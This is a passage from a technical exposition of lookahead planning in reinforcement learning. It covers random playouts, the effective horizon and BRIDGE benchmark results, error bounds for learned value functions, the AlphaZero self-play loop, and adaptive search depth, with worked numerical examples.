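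Up to logarithmic factors, this rule matches the guarantee of the optimistic planner that knows the reward range. It can do better when the differences between sequences shrink faster than the discount requires. If only a few sequences stay near the best one at every depth, the loss shrinks almost exponentially in n. A planner that can only reset the simulator and replay actions needs h steps to reach depth h, so it expands about $h_{max}/h^2$ leaves at depth h and reaches a maximum depth of order √n. The loss then shrinks almost exponentially in √n instead of n. In cases where the loss shrinks only polynomially, the rate keeps its form.

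Bartlett and colleagues extend the rule to noisy rewards. The planner has to measure each reward repeatedly and is not given the noise level, so it runs versions of the search side by side with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more repetitions and compares the best result from each at the end. Each version uses fewer repetitions at deeper levels, where discounting makes errors matter less. On a small two-action problem, this did better than an earlier optimistic planner called OLOP at four noise levels, even though OLOP was given the correct ranges of the rewards and the noise. OLOP did much worse with wrong ranges.

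All of this assumes deterministic transitions, so that each sequence of actions leads to one state. *Optimistic Planning in Markov Decision Processes Using a Generative Model* (Szörényi, Kedenburg and Munos, 2014) extends optimistic planning to random transitions using only a generative model. Bartlett and colleagues object that its algorithm, StOP, takes exponential time and requires the ranges of the rewards and the noise.

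## Random playouts beyond the search horizon

A planner that can't afford to search to the end of an episode can still sample what happens there. From each unfinished leaf it plays random actions until the episode ends, repeats this a few times, and uses the average return as the leaf estimate:

```
leaf_estimate(state):
    total = 0
    repeat m times:
        total = total + return of a random episode from a copy of state
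    return total / m
```

Random playouts can score the leaves of a plain fixed-depth search, much as they score new states in Monte Carlo tree search. Each playout samples the return under the random policy, so the average of m playouts estimates that policy's value at the leaf, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√m. The playout has to stop when the real episode would, so the copied state must include the step counter.

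In the walk, the leaf after "right, right" is position 4 with two steps left. A coin-flipping walker enters position 5 on the next move half the time, and otherwise can no longer get there, so the leaf is worth 5 instead of 0. With exact averages at every leaf, the two first moves score as follows:

| Search horizon d | Left, leaves at 0 | Right, leaves at 0 | Left, playouts | Right, playouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
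| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.875 | 2.875 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| 4 | 3 | 10 | 3 | 10 |

The d = 2 planner now goes right and collects the 10 instead of taking the 3. The d = 1 planner also collects the 10, and no longer depends on a favorable tie-breaking rule.

The averages are noisy when there are few playouts. At d = 1, a planner that runs one playout for each move wrongly goes left at the start in 39 per cent of searches. The error rate falls to 25 per cent with ten playouts for each move and to about 1 per cent with a hundred.

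### When random play ranks the actions correctly

A d-step search with playouts returns the same root value as d rounds of value iteration started from the random policy's values. If the playout averages are exact, the resulting policy never does worse than random play. This guarantee is weak (2.375 in the walk), and the planner usually does far better because it only needs to rank the actions correctly, as it does for the walker's first move.

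In one class of problems the ranking is always right. Suppose transitions are deterministic and the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal before time runs out. An action is then optimal exactly when a goal is still reachable after it, and random play reaches a reachable goal with some positive probability. So every action with a positive random-policy value is optimal, and every action with value 0 is a mistake (or nothing can be done any more). Laidlaw and colleagues prove this, and also bound the number of playouts. If random play succeeds with probability at least p after every action that keeps a goal reachable, then

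$$m \ge \frac{\ln(2H)}{p}$$

playouts per action give at least an even chance of a perfect episode. In an empty 5-by-5 gridworld with three actions and 100 steps, p is about 0.00137 and the formula asks for almost 3,900 playouts. A tighter calculation shows that two are enough. If only one sequence of H actions reaches the goal, p falls to $1/A^{H-1}$, where A is the number of actions, and playouts are no better than trying every sequence.

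He, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply the same property to training language models on mathematics. Writing an answer token by token is deterministic, every choice leads to a new text, and the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They prove that acting greedily on the values of uniformly random play is optimal in this setting. They describe earlier evidence as mainly empirical, but the 2023 proof already covers this case.

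Random tokens almost never produce a correct answer, so p is far too small for plain playouts. The training method of He and colleagues instead represents the values with the parameters of an already trained language model. On three sets of competition problems, an 8-billion-parameter model trained this way beat existing methods by 8.2 points in the share of problems solved on one attempt, and by 16.8 points in the share solved at least once in 256 attempts. These gains support the theorem only indirectly, because the theorem is about exact values and the method uses learned approximations.

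### Greedy Over Random Policy and the effective horizon

Greedy Over Random Policy, the restart-only learner of Laidlaw and colleagues, uses random playouts to choose an episode's actions one at a time. For each choice, it tries all $A^k$ action sequences of length k, its search horizon. It runs each sequence m times, then taking random actions to the end of the episode, and averages the returns. It keeps the first action of the sequence with the highest average.

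The cost is easy to count. There are H actions to settle, $A^k$ sequences for each, m episodes per sequence and H steps per episode:

$$H^2 A^k m = H^2 A^{\,k + \log_A m}$$

The exponent puts depth and playouts on one scale. With two actions, 1,024 playouts cost as much as ten more levels of search. The effective horizon is the smallest exponent that works:

$$h = \min_k \left(k + \log_A m_k\right)$$

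$m_k$ is the smallest number of playouts that gives the algorithm at least a 50% chance of returning an optimal policy with search horizon $k$. The paper's $H$ is $h$ here, and its episode length $T$ is the problem horizon $H$ here. By the definition of $h$, the algorithm needs $H^2A^h$ steps, while the worst case over all problems grows as $A^H$.

In the walk, with ties going right, k = 1 and m = 1 give a success probability of 0.53. This meets the lenient requirement of an even chance, so h = 1, the lowest possible value.

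The number of playouts depends mostly on how close the best two actions are. If acting greedily after a k-step search with exact averages is optimal, and no reward is negative, it is enough to have

$$m = 6 \ln\left(2HA^k\right) \cdot \max \frac{Q\,V^{*}}{\Delta^2}$$

where Q is an action's score in that search, V\* the state's optimal value and Δ the gap between the best score and the next best. The maximum runs over the states that an optimal policy visits. Halving the gap quadruples the playouts. For the walk with k = 1, the formula asks for 479 playouts where one will do, and Laidlaw and colleagues, who found it very loose in practice as well, used a tighter numerical bound in their experiments.

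Some simple cases show what h measures:

- If a single sequence of actions pays 1 and all others pay nothing, h is about H, and lookahead with playouts gains nothing.
- If every correct action pays 1 at once, h is close to 1 and hardly depends on H.
- If the same rewards all arrive at the end of the episode, h doesn't change, because playouts run to the end anyway. A search that scores its leaves at 0 would have to cover the whole episode.

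No learning algorithm can avoid exponential growth in h on all problems. For any h up to H, Laidlaw and colleagues construct problems with effective horizon at most h in which every algorithm needs on the order of $H^2A^h/h$ steps.

### A test on 155 benchmark problems

Whether h is small in practice has to be measured, and computing h requires a full table of the problem. Laidlaw and colleagues built such tables for 155 deterministic problems, some with tens of millions of states. The collection, called BRIDGE, has 67 problems from Atari games, 55 from the procedurally generated games of Procgen and 33 from MiniGrid, a set of gridworlds. The researchers then ran two standard learning algorithms, DQN and PPO (proximal policy optimisation), on each problem for 5 million steps. PPO adjusts a neural network's action probabilities directly.

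Acting greedily on the random policy's values, with no deeper search at all, was optimal in 104 of the 155 problems.

| Greedy on random-policy values | PPO found an optimal policy | PPO did not |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal (104 problems) | 80 | 24 |
| Not optimal (51 problems) | 15 | 36 |

PPO succeeded on 77 per cent of the first group and 29 per cent of the second. The theorem on goals explains some of the 104 problems where the property held, because it covers all 33 MiniGrid problems. The property also held in 71 of the other 122 problems (58 per cent), which is still far more than one would expect from a policy that ignores the state.

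Laidlaw and colleagues next compared $H^2A^h$ with older formulas for the number of steps a learner needs. "Typical error" below is the median factor by which a formula missed the actual number of steps, among problems the algorithm solved.

| Formula based on | Correlation, PPO | Typical error, PPO | Correlation, DQN | Typical error, DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 72 billion | 0.15 | 55 billion |
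| Time for random play to try every action in every state | 0.35 | 6.3 million | 0.27 | 3.9 million |
| Number of states and actions | 0.26 | 20 | 0.31 | 31 |
| Search horizon needed with leaves at 0 | 0.69 | 110,000 | 0.58 | 80,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 31 | 0.74 | 67 |

The last two rows give the relevant comparison for lookahead, because the two methods differ only in what they do at the leaves. The effective horizon was the smaller of the two in 82 per cent of the problems. It also predicted PPO's step counts about as well as DQN's step counts did (a correlation of 0.77).

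The effective horizon's advantage over older formulas is less clear for predicting only whether an algorithm will succeed. It was right for 86 per cent of problems with PPO and the same share with DQN. The best older formula was right for 75 per cent with PPO, but two older formulas reached 85 per cent with DQN. Always predicting success would have been right for 75 per cent of problems with DQN.

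It also had mixed success in predicting the effect of reward shaping, which adds small rewards for progress without changing the best policy. On 77 shaped versions of the gridworlds, the correlation between predicted and actual changes in step counts was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For the formula with leaves set to 0, the correlation was 0.20 for PPO and 0.70 for DQN.

Episodes in these problems last only 10 to 200 steps, and in most of the Atari problems the agent acts twice a second, so ten steps are five seconds of play. Laidlaw and colleagues left out any problem with more than 100 million states. They could not compute h for full-length games, but they ran Greedy Over Random Policy on deterministic versions of seven Atari games. It beat both PPO and DQN in two games and one of them in three others.

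### Problems with chance

Greedy Over Random Policy learns a fixed sequence of actions, which is of little use when the same actions can lead to different states. Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, replace its averages with function fitting. Their algorithm, SQIRL, settles the policy one time step at a time:

1. Play m episodes, using the policy learned so far for the earlier steps and random actions afterwards.
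2. Fit a neural network that predicts the rest of the return from the state and action k − 1 steps further on. This estimates the random policy's action values without ever visiting the same state twice.
3. Carry these values back with k − 1 rounds of value iteration, fitting a network in each round.
4. Fix the greedy policy for the current time step and move to the next.

The effective horizon for this setting is

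$$\bar{h} = \min_k \left(k + \log_A \frac{1}{\Delta_k^2}\right)$$

with the total reward scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $\Delta_k$ the smallest gap between the best and next-best action at any state. If the networks fit well on the kind of data they were trained on, the number of steps grows as $H^3A^{\bar{h}}$, times factors for k, the complexity of the fitted functions and the accuracy required.

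In the experiments, the environment repeated the previous action with probability 0.25 at every step, which made the BRIDGE problems random. In more than half of the 155 problems, acting greedily on the random policy's values still earned at least 95 per cent of the best return. PPO solved 96 problems, DQN 76, SQIRL 69 and Greedy Over Random Policy 26. SQIRL solved 85 per cent of the problems that both PPO and DQN solved, and none that both failed to solve. Its step counts correlated at 0.83 with PPO's and 0.56 with DQN's, while PPO's and DQN's correlated at 0.48 with each other. On six full-length Atari games, SQIRL beat both PPO and DQN in three and lost to both in two.

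This is good evidence that the two standard algorithms and SQIRL succeed on the same problems, but it doesn't prove that they succeed for the same reason. The step counts also make SQIRL look more practical than it is, because Laidlaw and colleagues tried k from 1 to 5 on each problem and searched for the smallest m that worked. They present SQIRL as a tool for understanding the other algorithms.

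### Where playouts mislead

Random playouts undervalue a position that is excellent only if played carefully. Suppose a walker is at position 1 with four steps left. Going left gives an immediate reward of 3, and going right four times gives 10. After one step to the right, random play reaches the 10 with probability 1/8 and the 3 with probability 1/4, for an average of 2, so a one-step search goes left. After two steps to the right the average is only 2.5, so a two-step search also goes left. After three it is 5, so a three-step search goes right. If the search valued leaves at 0 instead, it would need all four steps, so the playouts save one level of search in this example.

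They can also save nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues describe a problem in which one exact sequence of H actions pays 1, while a different first action pays 3/4 immediately. A search of depth k with playouts values the exact sequence at

$$\frac{1}{A^{H-k}}$$

With two actions, this is 1/2 when the search stops one step short of the end, which is still less than 3/4. The planner therefore takes the decoy unless its search covers the whole episode, and running more playouts makes that mistake more likely.

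Longer episodes can also require a larger k in real games. In the Atari game Atlantis, k = 1 is enough for the 20-step version, but the 30-step version needs k = 19. A 200-step version of Breakout needs k = 105. A longer episode doesn't always require a larger k, though. Freeway needs k = 1 at 70 steps, 39 at 100 and 3 at 200.

Karwowski and Douglas (2025), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, find the same error in a different kind of policy. They study models that choose each action according to how likely it is to lead to success, assuming that later actions will come from an untrained prior. In their example, a runner can take a ridge path, where the reward is 1 if the next turn is correct and 0 if it is wrong, or a forest path, where the expected reward is 3/4 whichever fork the runner takes. If the next turn is random, the ridge has an expected reward of 1/2,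 so the model is more likely to choose the forest. A runner who will choose the correct turn should take the ridge.

Karwowski and Douglas call the mismatch between such a policy and its own future behaviour incoherence, and prove that retraining the model on its own actions reduces it. On 140 small random problems, incoherence correlated with an estimate of the effective horizon (0.244) and with the share of states where acting greedily on random-policy values was wrong (0.395). They see this link as a theoretical justification for the effective horizon. The correlations are statistically clear but weak, so the two quantities overlap at most partly.

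In two-player games, random playouts can overrate a move because the simulated opponent replies at random. If a move wins against nine of ten replies and loses to the tenth, its average playout score is 0.9, but a competent opponent will always choose the tenth. A search that covers the opponent's reply corrects this, which is one reason to combine playouts with a tree.

Even so, random play is informative about many games. *Towards a Characterisation of Monte-Carlo Tree Search Performance in Different Games* (2024) collected 268,386 plays between 61 programs across 1,494 games, and found that one player's advantage under purely random play predicts results between tree-search programs fairly reliably. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) considers artificial game trees in which every inferior move sets the player back by a fixed amount. In these games, a one-step search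 with enough playouts picks the right move almost every time, however deep the tree. Later random mistakes have about the same average effect after any first move, so the loss from a bad first move remains visible in the playout averages. The paper counts this as a drawback, because such games are too easy to test search methods on.

Another limitation of the effective horizon, unrelated to misleading playouts, is that it treats every time step as a separate problem. On a 30-step version of Pong, Greedy Over Random Policy needed more than 80 million steps, while PPO and DQN each needed fewer than 500,000. Laidlaw and colleagues suspect that the networks learned to hit the ball once and reused the skill in every later rally, whereas the playout method had to work out each return from scratch.

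## Learned value estimates at the edge of the tree

Random playouts have two drawbacks as leaf estimates. They use many simulator calls at every leaf, and they measure how well random play would do from there, which can be far below what the planner itself could achieve. A learned value function avoids both. It is a function, usually a neural network, that engineers train beforehand to predict the return from a state. At an unfinished leaf $s_d$, the planner evaluates the function once and adds the result, discounted, to the rewards along the branch:

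$$r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{d-1} r_d + \gamma^{d}\, v_0(s_d)$$

Here v₀ is the learned function. A leaf where the episode has ended still scores exactly 0.

Learning the value estimate v₀ moves most of the work to before play begins. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* separates off-line training, which produces v₀, from on-line play, which has to choose a move in the time available. Engineers can often design the two parts independently, and a crude v₀ may be enough if the search is deep. v₀ can also be computed without data, for example by solving a simplified problem that drops some constraints or ignores some of the uncertainty.

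### Learned values and learned rewards

A learned reward model predicts the reward for one step or scores one finished outcome, such as a completed answer, while a learned value function predicts the sum of all future rewards. A planner adds rewards at every step and a value only once, at the leaf.

If the walk has no time limit and γ = 0.9, the optimal values at positions 1 to 4 are 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. Entering position 4 gives no reward, but its value is 10 because it already counts the prize on the next step. Suppose a planner with d = 2 uses these values as rewards for entering each position. From position 4, it can enter position 5 for 10, which ends the episode, or step back to 3 and return to 4 for 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18. It steps back every time and never collects the prize.

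A planner can spread a value over the steps if it uses the right weights. Suppose the search continues after each step with probability κ, and otherwise stops there and takes v₀ as the leaf estimate. *Multiple-Step Greedy Policies in Online and Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2018) shows that this is the same as solving a problem with discount factor κγ and the modified reward

$$r + (1-\kappa)\,\gamma\, v_0(s')$$

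With κ = 0.5 and exact values, stepping back from position 4 is worth 8.1, so the walker takes the 10. Setting κ = 0 gives one-step lookahead, and κ = 1 gives the optimal policy for any v₀.

A deeper search replaces a wrong value estimate with real rewards, and a search that reaches the end of the episode doesn't use v₀ at all. An error in a learned reward stays in the total at any depth, so a deeper search only optimises the wrong objective more thoroughly. But a learned reward stays valid as the agent improves, while a learned value is specific to one policy and becomes inaccurate when the policy changes.

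### How much a wrong value can cost

Suppose v₀ is within ε of the optimal value V\* at every state, and the simulator is exact. Compared with an optimal policy, the d-step lookahead policy then loses at most

$$\frac{2\gamma^{d}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

from any starting state. The proof relies on the identity between tree search and value iteration: a d-step search picks the same action as a one-step search on $v_{d-1}$, the values after d − 1 rounds of value iteration.

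Each round multiplies the error bound by γ. Suppose $v_k$ is within e of $V^*$ everywhere. The reward is exact, so $r + \gamma v_k(s')$ is within γe of $r + \gamma V^*(s')$ for every action and next state. Averaging over random next states can't increase the largest error. Neither can taking the maximum over actions, because if each action's value is off by at most γe, so is the maximum. So $v_{k+1}$ is within γe of $V^*$. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) proves this property, called contraction, for any two value functions. After d − 1 rounds, the error is at most $\gamma^{d-1}\varepsilon$.

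Now let a be the action the planner picks at state s, and b an optimal action. One more discount makes the planner's scores for a and b wrong by at most $\gamma^d\varepsilon$ each. In the worst case, the score for a is too high by that amount and the score for b too low by the same amount. Since the planner still preferred a,

$$Q^{*}(s,b) - Q^{*}(s,a) \le 2\gamma^{d}\varepsilon$$

This is the loss from one decision. If L is the policy's largest total loss from any state, the loss from s is the loss from this decision plus the discounted loss from the next state:

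$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi}(s) \le 2\gamma^{d}\varepsilon + \gamma L$$

The inequality holds at every state, including the one where the loss is L, so L ≤ 2γ^dε + γL. Solving for L gives the bound L ≤ 2γ^dε/(1 − γ).

The one-step case is a standard lemma, which *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) uses for a planner with learned values. *On the Sample Complexity of Discounted Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2026) proves it for agents that evaluate uncertain outcomes with a risk measure instead of an average. The argument still works because raising every value by ε raises the risk measure by no more than ε.

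A planner's loss can be as large as the bound allows. Suppose an agent in a room can either leave for free, after which every reward is 0, or pay a fee to stay one more step. Leaving is optimal, and every true value is 0. Let d = 2 and γ = 0.9, and let v₀ be +1 at the first state outside, −1 at the second and 0 everywhere else, so that ε = 1. If the agent leaves now, the search stops at the second state outside and scores −0.81. If it pays once and then leaves, the search stops at the first state outside and scores 0.81 minus the fee. The planner therefore pays any fee below 1.62. It faces the same choice at every step, so it keeps paying forever. As the fee approaches 1.62, the planner's loss approaches 16.2, which is the bound.

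*Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) gives a smaller bound, which for an exact simulator and a perfect search is

$$\frac{2\gamma^{d}\varepsilon}{1-\gamma^{d}}$$

or 8.5 in this example. Its proof treats a policy that does not replan after its first actions. An agent that carried out its whole two-step plan before searching again would pay the fee once and leave, losing at most 1.62. The replanning agent always intends to leave on the next step and never does, much like the walker that kept postponing the 3.

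### One overrated position

In the walk without a time limit, suppose the learned values are exact except that position 1 gets 10 instead of 7.29. These are the scores for each first move:

| Search horizon d | Position | Score of left | Score of right | Move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 8.1 | left |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 7.29 | right |
| 2 | 2 | 6.56 | 8.1 | right |
| 2 | 3 | 8.1 | 9 | right |
| 2 | 4 | 8.1 | 10 | right |

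At d = 1, the walker moves from 2 to 1 because the value estimate at 1 is wrongly 10. It then returns to 2, where the same estimate leads it left again, so it moves back and forth forever and earns nothing. At d = 2, the search looks past position 1 and uses the correct values beyond it, so the walker goes right three times and earns the optimal 8.1. The wrong estimate is used again at position 3, where position 1 is the leaf after two moves left, but two discounts reduce it to 8.1, which is less than the 9 for moving right.

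The bound is too loose to be useful here. With ε = 2.71, it allows a loss of 48.8 at d = 1 and 43.9 at d = 2, although the largest possible return is 10. It first falls below 10 at d = 17. The bound is loose because its proof assumes that the worst errors recur at every decision, whereas the walk has only one bad estimate, and a second step of search looks beyond it.

The planner needs only the right ranking of its actions. At position 2 with d = 1, it would still go right if position 1 had any value below 9, so overrating position 1 by 1.7 would do no harm. An error shared by all states is also harmless while every branch is unfinished, because it shifts every score equally. It can change the ranking once some branches finish, because their scores don't include an estimate. Suppose v₀ is too high by 3 at all four positions. At position 4, a planner with d = 1 compares the real 10 with 0.9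 × 12 = 10.8 for stepping back, so it steps back and then shuttles between 3 and 4 forever. A planner with d = 2 does the same, but one with d = 3 takes the prize.

### Values that err on the low side

The general bound is also weaker than the earlier one for leaves scored at 0. If rewards lie between 0 and $R_{max}$, scoring every leaf at 0 gives ε = $R_{max}/(1-\gamma)$. The earlier bound is then γ^dε, which is smaller than the general bound by a factor of 2/(1−γ), or 20 at γ = 0.9.

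The difference comes from the direction of the errors. With zero leaves and no negative rewards, one more round of value iteration never lowers a value, so the policy's return is at least the value the search computes. Efroni and colleagues, in their work on combining tree search with learning, give a condition that applies to any leaf estimates. They call the pair of value function and lookahead policy consistent if the last backup doesn't lower any state's value, so that $v_d \ge v_{d-1}$ everywhere. The policy's return is then at least $v_d$, and since $v_d$ is within γ^dε of V\*, so is the return.

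The exact values of any fixed policy meet this condition, and so do playout estimates without sampling noise. A trained network's estimates may violate it. The overrated position 1 violates the condition at d = 1, because a backup there lowers its value from 10 to 7.29.

Control engineers arrived at the same condition because they wanted stability, meaning a finite total cost. For problems that minimise cost, *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* requires that a backup never raise the terminal cost estimate, and shows that the lookahead policy is then stable. The shuttling walker is like an unstable controller, because each step looks reasonable but the walker never reaches its goal.

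### The AlphaZero loop

Training a value function requires examples of states and the returns that followed them, and those returns depend on the policy that was playing. More accurate values improve the search's play, which then provides better training examples. DeepMind's Go and chess programs repeat this cycle without using human games.

The first program in the series, AlphaGo, did use them. It learned from 30 million positions played by human experts before it improved through self-play, and in March 2016 it beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one. AlphaGo Zero followed in 2017 and started from nothing but the rules. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes its design in detail. One network takes a position and returns two things: a value v, which estimates the final result on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, and a probability p for each legal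 move. Training then repeats these steps:

1. At each position, run a Monte Carlo tree search of 1,600 simulated lines. When a line reaches a new position, the network scores it, and v takes the place of a playout.
2. Turn the visit counts at the root into move probabilities π, and play a move drawn from them.
3. At the end of the game, record the result z as +1 or −1, and store every position with its π and z.
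4. Adjust the network's parameters θ so that v moves towards z and p towards π, and play more games with the new network.

The fourth step minimises

$$(z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a) \ln p(a) + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error in the predicted result. The second is smallest when the network's move probabilities equal those from the search, and the third keeps the parameters from growing large.

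Inside the tree, the search picks the move with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + c_{\text{puct}}\; p(a)\; \frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1 + N(s,a)}$$

where Q is the average value of the lines through that move so far and the N's count visits. The probabilities matter because Go has roughly 250 legal moves. Spread evenly, 1,600 lines would give each move six or seven, hardly enough to look at the replies. With the constant at 1 and 400 visits to a position, an untried move with probability 0.1 gets a bonus of 2, and one with probability 0.001 gets a bonus of 0.02. Since Q lies between −1 and 1, the search tries the first move almost at once and may never try the second.

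The program might never discover good moves to which its network assigns low probability. To reduce this risk, AlphaGo Zero adds random noise to the move probabilities at the root. For the first 30 moves of a game, it also picks moves at random in proportion to their visit counts instead of always playing the most visited move.

The loop works because the search is a stronger player than the network alone. Training the network to imitate π gives it some of that strength, and the next search starts from a better network. After 72 hours of self-play, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than the version that had beaten Lee Sedol. AlphaZero extended the method to chess and other games. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* stresses that even the trained network isn't accurate enough to play on its own, and the program still searches at every move when it competes. The paper credits the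 strength of such programs mainly to their long lookahead, and less to the trained evaluator.

The loop is an approximate form of policy iteration, which alternates between computing the values of the current policy and acting greedily on them. *Beyond the One Step Greedy Approach in Reinforcement Learning* proves that if both steps are exact and the greedy step looks h moves ahead, each round multiplies the distance to the optimal values by at most γ^h.

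Approximate values remove the guarantee of steady progress. *Reliable Critics* (2025) explains that function approximation overestimates some actions and underestimates others, so a greedy update can make the policy worse. Many training methods respond by limiting how far the policy may move in one update. Lookahead also helps. If each round adds an error of at most ε to the values, Efroni and colleagues bound the eventual loss, for the form of training they recommend, by

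$$\frac{2\gamma^{h}\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)(1-\gamma^{h})}$$

At γ = 0.9, this is 180ε for one-step lookahead, 29ε for five steps and 11ε for ten.

### What to train the values towards

AlphaGo Zero trains its value function on the final result of each game. In many other systems, waiting for the end is impractical, or a single win or loss is too noisy a signal. These systems follow the policy for m steps, add up the rewards, and use the value function itself to estimate the remainder, which is called bootstrapping. Efroni and colleagues show that the obvious choice of values for the remainder can fail.

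That choice is to bootstrap from the old v₀. If the error in v₀ is at most ε, the error in the new training targets can be as large as

$$(\gamma^{m} + \gamma^{h})\,\varepsilon$$

where h is the search depth. The γ^h part arises because the lookahead policy isn't optimal. The γ^m part is what remains of the old error after m discounted steps. For γ = 0.9, m = 1 and h = 2, the factor is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71, so a round of training can make the values worse.

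The search can instead bootstrap from the values $v_{h-1}$ that it has already computed at the root's children. This gives a factor of γ^h for any m, or 0.81 in the same case, provided the starting values meet the consistency condition.

An example from the paper reaches the worst case exactly. The discount factor is 0.9, and an agent at a fork can take a road that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever, worth 10 in total, or a shortcut that gives 1.9 at once and nothing afterwards. The old values are 0 everywhere except at the end of the shortcut, where the value is −10, so the largest error is 10. A two-step search scores the road at 1 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.9 and the shortcut also at 1.9, because the agent can move on from the end of the shortcut to a state with value 0. If the tie goes to the shortcut, bootstrapping from the old value at its end gives a target of 1.9 − 9 = −7.1 for the fork.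 The fork's true optimal value is 10, so the error grows to 17.1. Bootstrapping instead from the value of 0 that the search had already computed for the end of the shortcut gives a target of 1.9 and an error of 8.1.

Longer rollouts also fix the problem, but they require more simulation. With h = 2, the first factor drops below 1 only when m reaches 16 for γ = 0.9, and only when m reaches 390 for γ = 0.99.

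Efroni and colleagues compared the two targets on small gridworlds with γ = 0.97, counting simulator calls until the values converged. Bootstrapping from the old values took up to about ten times as many calls when m was small, and the gap closed as m grew. With random errors of up to 0.3 in every evaluation, deeper search brought both methods closer to optimal, with a larger gain for the method that used the search's values. The old-value method still converged in the noiseless tests. The theorem shows that a single round can increase the error, but does not settle whether training as a whole can diverge.

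They also suggest that AlphaGo Zero could be improved by using the search's values as training targets. Their theorem supports this only indirectly. AlphaGo Zero plays each game to the end, so its targets contain no old leaf values, and in the theory the two methods become identical as m grows. Any gain would have to come from lower noise, since a single game result of ±1 is a rough estimate of the value of a mid-game position.

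Divergence does occur when the value function has too few parameters to fit every state. Winnicki, Lubars and colleagues (2021), in *The Role of Lookahead and Approximate Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning*, extend a classic two-state example to show it. Suppose a single weight w sets both values, with w for state 1 and 2w for state 2. If w is positive, state 2 looks better, and the agent moves there from either state. With γ = 0.9 and one-step targets, the target at both states is 1.8w plus a reward. The least-squares fit then sets the new weight to

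$$\frac{1 \times 1.8w + 2 \times 1.8w}{1^2 + 2^2} = 1.08\,w$$

plus a constant. The weight grows by 8 per cent a round without limit, although the true values are bounded. One more step of rollout, or of lookahead when training uses the search's values, multiplies the targets by another 0.9. The factor becomes 0.97 and the weight settles. Winnicki and colleagues prove that training converges in general if the lookahead and the rollout together are long enough. How long depends on the features that describe the states, and at most logarithmically on the number of states.

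### Choosing the depth state by state

Deeper lookahead reduces the number of training rounds but increases the computation in each. *Policy Mirror Descent with Lookahead* (2024) finds this trade-off for a family of gradual policy updates. All the results above use one depth for every state, which wastes computation on states where a shallow search would be enough.

*Planning and Learning with Adaptive Lookahead* (Rosenberg, Hallak and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the waste in searching deeply from every state with a long chain of states that gives a reward only at the far end. The initial policy quits at once in every state. Each round of policy iteration with h-step lookahead corrects h more states, working back from the end of the chain. But in each round, a deep search changes the decision only in the few states just behind the last corrected one. With two actions, searching ten steps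 deep from each of 1,000 states takes about a million simulator steps per round. One-step searches from every state, plus a single search of each depth from 2 to 10, can make the same progress in about 4,000 steps.

The difficulty is finding those states. Both of the paper's algorithms start with a one-step backup in every state and measure how far each result is from the optimal value. The first then searches deeper wherever this error exceeds a chosen fraction of the largest error, and converges almost as fast as searching deeply everywhere. The second fixes the share of states to search at each depth, always choosing the states with the largest errors. For example, it might search two steps deep in 30 per cent of the states, four steps in 20 per cent and eight steps in 10 per cent.

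Measuring the distance to the optimal value requires knowing that value, which is what the algorithm is trying to find, so Rosenberg and colleagues use an approximation. The fixed-budget method is less sensitive to approximation error because it only requires the states to be in roughly the right order, whereas the threshold method requires a bound on that error.

The tests of the threshold and fixed-budget methods used a 30-by-30 maze of four rooms with γ = 0.98. In roughly 90 per cent of the states, a one-step backup reduced the error by more than the theory guarantees, so deep searches there would have gained little. The threshold method used about as many simulator calls as the best fixed depth at every threshold tested. The fixed-budget method matched the best fixed depth and clearly beat it for some budgets. It also matched the best fixed depth when the approximate values came from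 a coarse version of the maze, with squares of up to 5 by 5 cells merged into one state, even when the total included the computation needed to solve that version. The main practical gain is not having to find the best fixed depth by trial and error first.

For Atari games, a neural network replaces the table of values, and the program ranks the current state against a sample of past states to decide how deep to search. It also needs a separate value estimate for each depth, because training failed when a single estimate mixed the returns of different policies. Compared with fixed depths from 0 to 3, the adaptive version learned faster on two of four games and matched the best fixed depth on the other two. The adaptive version needs a trained depth-0 agent to supply the approximate optimal values.

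Search depth can also vary with the time step. In *Online Planning with Lookahead Policies*, Efroni and colleagues store values only for every h-th time step and always search as far as the next stored one. In a six-step episode with h = 3, the search depths are 3, 2, 1, 3, 2, 1, and their bound on the total reward lost while learning is one-fifth of the bound for h = 1, but each step takes more computation.

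This method deliberately starts with values that are too high and corrects each one when the agent visits that state. In the walk, these updates let even the d = 1 planner reach the prize. At position 2, it raises that position's value to 9 and goes left. At position 1, it finds that the best move is worth only 8.1, stores that value and goes right. Back at position 2, left now scores 7.29 and right 8.1, so it goes right, toward the prize. The detour reduces the return from 8.1 to 6.56 in that episode, but later episodes don't repeat it.

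### From TD-Gammon to current planners

The combination of search and trained values is older than AlphaZero. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used a neural network to score positions. Its 1996 version searched only a move or two ahead, played several more moves from each leaf with a fast one-step player, and used the network to score the resulting position. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* credits this truncated rollout with much of the program's strength. The program's style of play was also unlike that of human experts.

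Early evidence on training targets came from chess programs. In 1999, Baxter, Tridgell and Weaver compared two ways of learning an evaluation function from play. TDLeaf(λ), which trained on the value computed by the tree search, did better than a method that trained on the evaluation function's own score of the position. Efroni and colleagues see their theorem as an explanation of that result, and note that the 2015 chess program Giraffe used a deep-learning version of TDLeaf(λ).

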